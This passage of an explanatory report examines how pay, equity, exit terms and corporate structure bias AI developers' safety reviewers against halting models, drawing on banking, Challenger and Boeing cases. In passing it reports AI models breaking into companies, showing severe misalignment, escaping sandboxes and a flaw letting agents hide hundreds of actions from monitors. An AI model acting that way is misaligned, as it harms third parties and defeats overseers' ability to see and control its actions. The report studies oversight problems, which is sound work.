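| Overruled warnings that became public | 3 | 3 |
| Halting rate that outsiders see | 73% | 73% |
| True halting rate | 25% | 75% |

Counting announced halts can't show whether a developer's reviewers are biased. A company that publicises its caution and hides its risks could have the same public record as one that abandons many models without telling anyone.

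There is good evidence that both kinds of decision stay hidden. The public knows about testers' doubts over the GPT-4o update because the update failed and OpenAI explained why. Anthropic revealed only after its incidents that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for too long. This fits a bias towards judging unwelcome evidence more harshly, but Anthropic did not say how often the reviewers had been right to dismiss a warning.

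Halts can also stay secret for months. Anthropic's February rollback took six months to become public. Anthropic first disclosed its pretraining delay in the risk factors of the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as Tech Trenches points out, and the delay made headlines only when Amodei wrote about it five weeks later. Google's models broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. More decisions from late 2026 will probably become public in 2027.

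Companies can also choose how to describe a delay. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or can check when the work begins. It accepts that something was probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a company could still cite safety afterwards to explain a product that was late for ordinary technical reasons. On the day Altman postponed the open-weight model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open model of its own. His explanation may still be true, but outsiders could not tell whether the rival release had influenced him.

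This record also leaves out cases in which nobody raised an alarm. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the break-ins. OpenAI wrote in July that tests never perfectly match real use, so a developer also needs limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. Reviewers who approve a dangerous model after reassuring tests may have been unbiased but badly informed. If the company had a reason not to test more thoroughly, the bias came earlier, in its choice of tests.

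A fairer count would start with the warnings. A developer could log every serious warning before deciding how to respond, then show outsiders the full list and what followed. Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that the companies' announcements did not reveal. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

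## What staff, executives and investors lose when a release is stopped

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so someone who stops a release may lower their own pay. Anthropic offers shares well beyond its research teams. A 2024 advertisement for an administrative job there described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

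### Options, vesting and share sales

The usual awards are stock options and restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, so it becomes more valuable as the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge. Both have to vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying at the company. Anyone who leaves normally loses the part that has not vested.

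Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest over four years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that they also carried a condition linked to the company's stock-market listing. Until November 2026, even employees who had met the service requirement could not receive these shares, so anything that threatened the listing also put their pay at risk. But Anthropic disclosed in August that it had paused its riskier training, so this incentive did not prevent every halt.

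VCCircle reports that holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The full amount averages roughly $22 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although former staff own some of the options and early recruits own far more than recent ones. Before the listing, Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each, but Reuters could not verify the estimate.

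Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they depend on sales that their employer arranges. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes a much larger sale in April 2026, which let current and former employees and other shareholders sell about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each. OpenAI's sales have been larger still, according to a report in The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). A halt just before one of these sales could lower the price staff receive or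 cause the sale to be cancelled.

Anthropic's listing let its staff sell their shares, but only gradually. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's next results. After that, most must commit to each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading. They also stop a reviewer from selling just before a halt becomes public, so the reviewer loses money if the halt lowers the share price.

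### What a halt costs a reviewer who owns shares

Suppose a safety reviewer has a salary of $300,000 and $2 million in company shares, half of them unvested. A one-month delay lowers the share price by 1%, abandoning the model lowers it by 10%, and a disaster traced to the company lowers it by 60%. In most of the cases below, halting the model also carries a 5% chance that the reviewer loses the job and, with it, the $1 million in unvested shares. All these numbers are invented. A reviewer who thought only about the shares would have a halting threshold equal to the expected loss from halting divided by the loss from a disaster, as in the threshold model.

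| Decision | Expected loss from halting | Loss if a disaster follows release | Reviewer's halting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month delay, job secure | $20,000 | $1.2 million | 1.7% |
| One-month delay, job at risk | $70,000 | $1.2 million | 5.8% |
| The same, but the reviewer will sell $900,000 of shares before any disaster | $70,000 | $660,000 | 11% |
| Abandoning the model, job at risk | $250,000 | $1.2 million | 21% |
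| The same, but the reviewer will sell $900,000 of shares before any disaster | $250,000 | $660,000 | 38% |

In the first row, the reviewer is quite cautious because a disaster would destroy much of the value of the same shares that a delay puts at risk. The size of the holding does not change the threshold there, since a reviewer with $20 million in shares would lose ten times as much from either outcome. But a larger holding gives the share price more weight against the reviewer's concern for the public.

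The risk of losing the job more than triples the reviewer's threshold for a delay, because losing the job means losing any unvested shares. Being able to sell shares also makes the reviewer more permissive, especially about harms that take years to appear. Restrictions on selling therefore benefit safety by keeping employees exposed to the later consequences of their decisions.

Options can distort the decision much more than shares can. When the share price is $83, an option with an exercise price of $3 is worth $80 and behaves much like a share. An option with an exercise price of $70 is worth only $13 if exercised at once, and a 10% fall in the share price would remove nearly two-thirds of that. A disaster could at most make the option worthless, so someone who held only these options would abandon a model only if the chance of disaster were above 64%. Restricted stock units don't have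 this problem because they have no exercise price.

The example leaves out people's concern for others, which can matter even when they plan to give the money away. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy, although they can revoke these pledges, according to IBTimes UK. A founder who gives away most of a fortune personally loses less from a halt. But someone who hopes to fund good causes with the shares may find it easier to believe that a high share price is good for the world.

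### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Three days later, most of the staff had signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to remove Altman.

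The employees would have lost little by carrying out the threat, because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered them all jobs and promised to match their pay. By 22 November, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

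We can't tell from the letter whether the staff were protecting their payout. The directors had explained very little, many employees admired Altman, and refusing to sign must have been awkward when almost every colleague had. Comparing employees who had a lot to sell with those who had nothing might help separate these motives, but more than nine in ten signed, so the signing rates of the two groups would differ little.

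The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the episode for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make anyone stay to work for his replacement. A board that wanted to shut down a company's main line of research could face the same problem.

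*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a sudden pause could provoke a similar backlash, though its author admits to knowing very little about the companies' internal governance. Researchers who make models more capable have high status within their company, and rivals would gladly hire them. If they left for a developer that had not paused, they would take their knowledge with them, and the pause might not slow AI development. The essay recommends that companies warn staff early, plan other projects for them and offer paid leave, perhaps for several years.

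No comparable revolt is known to have followed the halts of 2026. Anthropic has been moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is close to what the essay recommends, but these employees expect model-building to resume within months, and their shares remained valuable. Nobody has yet tested how staff would react to a halt lasting years.

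### Exit terms and resignations

An employee who thinks a company is releasing unsafe models can resign, but OpenAI made this unusually expensive. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Vesting normally gives employees some independence because they keep what they have earned, even if they leave and criticise the company.

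Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and said it would not cancel vested equity. It had also been able to exclude former staff from share sales, which can matter almost as much as losing the equity when a company is private. In June it said it would treat current and former employees alike.

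Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose equity that, by his own account, made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later changed its policy, which allowed him to keep the equity.

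Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his first shares would have vested two months later, so he gave up unvested equity. He argued that he no longer had any reason to exaggerate Anthropic's prospects, though he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

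Both men were willing to give up money for their beliefs. Their cases don't show how many colleagues had similar doubts but stayed so that more of their equity would vest.

Anthropic's listing may make it easier for staff to leave. By the end of September, about 61% of the paper gains on its options had vested, and the owners can now begin to sell. An employee with several million dollars in the bank can risk annoying a manager or resigning. Once they have sold some shares, the wealthiest staff are therefore more independent than their large holdings suggest. Newer employees have less freedom because most of their awards have not vested.

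### Computing contracts and ageing models

As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, Financial Express reports. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The commitments include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month under separate agreements once all the promised computers are available.

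Anthropic owes this money whether or not it releases a particular model, so a halt doesn't change the bill. By contrast, a company that paid only for the computers it used could save money by stopping a training run, offsetting part of the lost revenue. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use, while many of its costs are fixed. The company therefore warns that slow growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

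A short delay is unlikely to cause such a crisis. Six weeks of payments to SpaceXAI come to about $4.3 billion, but Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers or test safeguards while a training run waits. At the end of June, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments and had yet to receive most of the $81 billion that its listing initially raised. These contracts give executives much more reason to fear a halt of a year or two than one of six weeks.

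The company also needs new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download for free trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Anthropic held back Mythos for about that long. An unreleased model still becomes outdated as rivals improve, so the company may never recover the revenue it lost by waiting.

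Halting internal use of a model could damage Anthropic's plans even more than halting its release. Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that the core of its business is using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic would lose to rivals if it failed at this. On that reading, a reviewer who stops researchers from using a new model threatens the company's ability to make later products as well as the next one.

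Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models. If Anthropic halted a model, they would lose some resale revenue and perhaps some of the value of their shares, but Anthropic would still owe them rent. A default would hurt them much more. Ordinary shareholders receive no rent, and they paid a price that assumed rapid growth. In late November, investors valued the company at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said the growth plan was "largely priced in", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*.

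### How the stock market reacted to a delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares fall 6% before trading*. Five days later they were below $83, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes as part of a wider fall in technology shares. Axios published its report on employees' fears about unreleased models that same day, but the shares had already been falling.

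On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened, according to Nolan, and closed 15.86% higher at $106.45, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. This may suggest that investors did not think the delay would be expensive. The rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value in a day. Each co-founder has an interest in more than 240 million shares, so it was worth roughly $3.5 billion to each of them on paper.

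The delay probably does not explain the whole rise. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October prospectus, as Tech Trenches points out, so much of the news was old. The index company MSCI was also due to add Anthropic to its global indexes after trading closed that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. One firm estimated that these funds might buy up to 30% of the shares sold in the listing by the end of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished*.

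Other news may also have lifted Anthropic's shares. Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in a form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which investors could have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. AI shares were generally rising, and Alphabet gained 7.4%. Some buyers may also have thought Anthropic was cheap after the previous week's fall. One day's price for a newly listed and very volatile share isn't enough evidence to separate these effects.

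The rise makes it hard to argue that investors punish every delay, as does an earlier funding round. In May 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public, investors valued the company at $965 billion, up from less than $20 billion two years before. The 1% fall assumed in the example may therefore be too pessimistic for a short delay. But a company that postpones training can still sell its current products, and investors have not yet shown how they would react if Anthropic withdrew a popular model or abandoned a finished one.

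OpenAI has no public share price, and Altman gave safety as a reason for delaying a listing. In September 2026 he told Fortune that a listing that year would come at an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). However, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, although she had not ruled out an earlier one (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). The New York Times had reported in June, when SpaceX shares had fallen sharply, that OpenAI was considering such a delay (BusinessToday, *2026 public debut*, 2026).

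Safety may have been the deciding reason for the postponement, but it was probably not the only one. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and did not urgently need more. The postponement spares its executives daily scrutiny from stock market investors, while its staff must keep relying on share sales that the company arranges.

### What happens to employees who speak out

The best evidence on career losses comes from other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

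Those are the employees' own accounts, and the figure excludes people who stayed anonymous, often to avoid this treatment. Exposing a fraud to outsiders is also far more hostile than advising colleagues to delay a model. An AI researcher may also have better job prospects after speaking out. Anthropic hired Jan Leike within two weeks of his public criticism of OpenAI. A strong job market for safety researchers would make speaking out much less risky than it was for an accountant at a company committing fraud.

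Dyck and colleagues also found that money encourages people to come forward. In health care, employees who sue companies for defrauding the government can keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A similar reward could help offset an employee's loss of unvested shares.

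California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, which was one of the requests in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

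The law protects the people who matter most for internal review when they report a danger, even if the danger involves no separate breach of the law. It doesn't protect every employee in this way, cover reports to journalists or pay a reward. A reviewer who wins a retaliation case may recover what they lost, but someone who only expects a smaller share award next year would find it hard to prove a case.

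The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. American securities law protects employees of public companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay an informant 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. These rewards could be very large, but they are available only if the company has broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its safeguards. A company that releases a dangerous model after describing the danger honestly might not have done so.

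### Linking pay to safety

No leading AI developer is publicly known to tie its reviewers' pay to whether their safety judgements turn out to be right. Anthropic's restricted stock units vest based on length of service and the company's stock market listing. The nearest example is Microsoft, which announced in 2024, after hackers broke into its systems, that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. That policy covers executives rather than reviewers, and it concerns the protection of Microsoft's systems more than the dangers of AI models.

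Safety bonuses are hard to design well. Rewarding staff for each year without an incident would give them a reason to hide incidents, and rewarding halts would lead reviewers to stop harmless models. A company could wait several years before paying the bonus to see which judgements were right, but it would still rarely learn what a halted model would have done.

A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* makes a simpler proposal to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the company stopped advancing its models. Another suggests that companies buy back the shares their staff already have. This would remove reviewers' direct loss from a halt, but also their direct loss from a disaster, so it would help most with decisions to abandon a model and least with short delays. Reviewers might still be biased, as the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment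 were even on a fixed fee. A company could partly protect its reviewers by letting their shares vest immediately if it dismissed them after they had recommended a halt. In the example, that would lower the threshold for a one-month delay from 5.8% to 1.7%, and it would cost the company nothing unless it dismissed someone.

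## Whether risk officers inside a company can stop its business

Protecting a reviewer's shares would reduce what they stand to lose by recommending a halt, but someone more powerful would still have to act on the recommendation. Banks have long employed people to restrain the colleagues who make them money. A chief risk officer monitors the risks that traders and lenders take, much as a safety team at an AI developer monitors its researchers and product teams. We know more about how this works in banks, because they publish a good deal about how they are organised and because bad loans eventually come to light.

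### Whether powerful risk officers make banks safer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They used the companies' public filings to build an index of how much power each gave to risk management between 1994 and 2009. Four parts of the index concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee in charge of risk: whether any of its independent directors has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee.

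They compared this index with each company's tail risk, measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across the sample was 4.7%. Companies with an index one standard deviation higher had a tail risk about 5% lower the next year, equivalent to a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the difference was about 13%, equivalent to a fall of 4.1%. Companies with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and better profits.

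These results don't prove that the risk officers prevented the losses. A cautious company may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Companies' responses to Russia's 1998 financial crisis provide some evidence for this. Those whose shares fell most that year did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, and their risk management remained weaker for the next decade.

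To test whether stronger risk management causes lower tail risk, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's index from the changes that other companies of similar size made after 1998. A higher predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. But this method works only if those changes affected a company's risk solely through its own risk management, which is doubtful because the companies often operate in the same markets. Ellul and Yerramilli think that powerful risk officers and cautious preferences both matter, and that their effects are very difficult to separate.

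The board may have mattered more than the risk officer during the crisis. When the index is split in two, better oversight by the board's risk committee accounts for most of the reduction in bad loans and tail risk, while the risk officer's relative pay is linked mainly to higher profits. Over the whole period, neither part had a significant effect on its own in comparisons of each company only with itself over time.

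Every company in the sample had a risk officer by 2008, so having one could not explain why some survived and others failed. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, the chief risk officer should report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*. But the paper points out that a bank could comply and still treat the requirement as a nuisance.

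### How pay changes what loan officers see

The best evidence that incentives cause different decisions comes from less senior staff. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011; final version published 2015) recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed, so the experimenters knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session an officer saw six files: four good loans, one that had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down.

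The experimenters randomly assigned the officers to different pay schemes, and the officers made more than 14,000 decisions. The amounts below are in rupees (100 rupees were worth about $2.25).

| Scheme | Approve a loan that is repaid | Approve a loan that defaults | Decline a loan | Effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 71% of loans approved |
| Penalty for defaults | 50 | −100 | 0 | Slightly fewer overall; 11 percentage points fewer of the loans that defaulted |
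| Bonus for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 percentage points more |

Officers on the volume bonus would have approved every loan if they cared only about money. They didn't, which suggests that professional pride or worry about their reputation restrained them. Under the penalty scheme, officers read more of each file, caught more bad loans and earned the lender about $150 to $175 more per approved loan, or roughly 3% of the typical loan.

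Officers on the volume bonus also rated the same applicants as safer, even though the experimenters had told them that nobody would review their risk ratings or pay for them. The difference was up to 0.16 standard deviations in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 0.3. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers may have looked less hard for problems, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or convinced themselves that the loans were good. The third explanation would be close to the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors, but all three are consistent with the experiment's results.

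A loan book approved under a lax scheme can therefore look safer on paper than one approved under a strict scheme. The same could happen at an AI developer if the people who rate a model's risks also gain from its release, and directors who saw only the ratings would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Safety bonuses may be less effective if a company waits to see who was right before paying them, since a three-month delay undid the penalty scheme's effect on how much information officers bought. A company that wants strict reviewers may also do better to choose conscientious people than to adjust their bonuses. Under the baseline scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45% more of each file than one at the 25th, while moving from the baseline to the penalty scheme raised reading by only 23%.

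The experimenters assigned the pay schemes at random, so we can be confident that pay caused the differences. But the loans were old, the payments came to little more than an hour's wages, and no manager was waiting for an answer. The experiment shows how incentives affect a person's judgement of risk. It did not test whether that person could stop a powerful colleague.

Replacing judgement with fixed rules doesn't remove the problem. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that approved loans using only a cut-off score based on recorded facts, and rewarded its officers for volume. When an application fell short, officers increasingly re-entered it with different details until it passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default. An AI developer with a fixed test threshold could guard against similar retries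 by recording every attempt.

### Reporting bad news before a successor does

A reviewer may not report a problem because doing so would reveal their own earlier mistake. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that a bank could reduce this reluctance by routinely moving its loan officers to new borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether the borrower would repay. The bank also relied more on the officers' reports in its lending decisions.

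In an earlier version of the study, Hertzberg and colleagues argue that the officers changed their reports to protect their careers, because admitting that a loan has gone wrong hurts an officer's prospects less than having a successor discover it. The evidence about cause is fairly strong, because the officers changed their reports when a handover was approaching, and handovers normally resulted from the policy rather than the officer's own wishes. However, the study covers only one bank, and honest reports are useful only if somebody acts on them.

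Rotation also has drawbacks. *Costs of Job Rotation* argues that rotation works best when the important information can be checked. If much of what an officer knows is impression, nobody can tell later whether the officer or the successor was to blame for a bad outcome, so both have less reason to work hard. In safety reviews of AI models, a reviewer can pass on a test score to a successor, but a vague doubt, like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o, would be hard to hand over.

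A developer could get much of the benefit without moving anyone by having a second team re-examine some approved models. A reviewer who knew this might happen would have more reason to mention doubts during the first review. Under the threshold model, someone would be more likely to trace a wrongful release to the reviewer, who would therefore halt at a lower probability of harm.

### Why traders can ignore an independent risk officer

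Before the financial crisis, traders around the world earned steady income by insuring others against rare disasters. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar point out in *Financial Risk Management* that risk departments should have stopped banks from counting all of this income as profit and made sure they kept enough capital to cover a disaster. Banks had risk departments, but the departments failed to do this. Ellul and Yerramilli cite the paper for the argument that when traders are rewarded heavily for gains and lose little from failures, the imbalance can be so great that no risk officer can restrain them.

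An invented example shows why the officer's independence may not be enough. Suppose a bet earns a bank $10 million in 19 years out of 20 and loses $400 million in the other. On average the bank loses $10.5 million a year, so its risk officer forbids the bet. A trader who makes it anyway has a 50% chance of being caught and losing a job worth $1 million, an expected loss of $500,000. If the trader's bonus is 2% of profits, with no share of losses, the bet is worth $190,000 a year to the trader, so the trader obeys. If the bonus is 10%, the bet is worth $950,000, so the trader ignores the rule, even though the officer is just as independent.

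Traders can often act before anyone notices, but a product team can't release a major AI model in secret. Researchers inside the company are more like traders, since they start experiments and decide what access to give a model. A safety officer who controls releases but not research may therefore have little power over internal deployment.

Competition can weaken a risk department even when nobody disobeys it. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race one another for trading opportunities and find it more expensive to check risks when time is short. Each firm that skips the checks puts more time pressure on the others, so all of them may abandon risk management even though they would be better off if they all kept it. If AI developers are in a similar position, making one company's safety team more independent may do little to reduce the pressure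 on that team.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but cold made them stiff and slow to do so. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had tried to stop the launch because of the cold's effect on the seals.

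The forecast was for temperatures below freezing. In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected that there was no clear link with temperature, because gas had leaked past the seals on a warm day too. One of them, Larry Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

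Thiokol's team left the call to talk privately. After the engineers repeated their objections, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of launching, without asking the engineers to vote. The company rejoined the call after about half an hour and reversed its recommendation.

Thiokol's recommendation against launching could probably have stopped the launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, had said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The company gave up this power because its managers had come to accept an unusual burden of proof. Normally, the contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected to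 prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe.

The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was thin. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the flights without seal damage and found a clear pattern. Seals had shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers did not assemble this case in the one evening they had. If NASA's managers had been required to prove that a launch below freezing was safe, they would have had no evidence, because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

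The commission concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. After years of studying documents and interviewing the people involved, the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to what she called the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its standards. She found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly broken rules or gambled with lives.

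Engineers first found hot gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the problem, concluded that there was a safety margin and a second seal in reserve, and formally accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared later, they studied it and accepted the risk again. Each safe flight seemed to confirm the previous decision, and many of the engineers who objected in January 1986 had taken part in these earlier reviews. By then, anyone objecting had to overturn several years of the group's own official findings, and NASA's culture gave little weight to a worry that nobody could express in numbers.

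Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the commission does, but her account is less convincing for the last half-hour, when a manager told an engineer to stop thinking like an engineer. Structure and pressure both contributed, because the group had already accepted the underlying danger and a manager's blunt remark was then enough to reverse the recommendation.

NASA could halt a launch. It called off Challenger's the day before the disaster, when workers had trouble with a hatch handle and the wind became too strong. Everyone could see those problems, and the rules on wind were clear. AI developers may likewise find it easier to halt after a model escapes its sandbox than after a series of slightly worrying results, each a little worse than the last one they accepted. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, could be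 a reasonable exception or the first of several. A reviewer could check whether standards are slipping by comparing each new model with the original standard as well as with the previous model.

NASA's safety office was little help. The commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference, and that Marshall's safety staff worked under the people whose work they were supposed to check.

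### Boeing's authorised representatives

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft as safe, had left much of the checking to "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who approved designs and tests on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them.

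The Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee examined this arrangement in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Authorised representatives learned of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more demanding certification and training, and an authorised representative agreed to a plan to play down its novelty outside the company.

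Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time before flying the MAX. The representatives could tell what their managers wanted without knowing about this contract.

A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. It may be more worrying that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure, because the company's own system for protecting their independence would then have missed many cases. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision, and most respondents did not say they had felt any. But the representatives had a legal duty to the public and a regulator to turn to, while a safety reviewer at an AI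 developer usually has neither.

The report also describes how, in June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to shut down the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson told the committee that he said the armed forces had stopped work over smaller concerns, and was told that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Production continued. His worries were about the quality of assembly, not MCAS, and investigators did not blame the crashes on the problems he described, so his case shows how the company treated a warning but not what heeding it would have changed.

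Challenger and the MAX show how people who know about a danger can lose the argument over it or never raise it. We can't use them to estimate how often internal reviewers fail, because investigators study disasters in great detail but seldom write at length about a launch that an engineer managed to stop.

### To whom safety staff answer at AI developers

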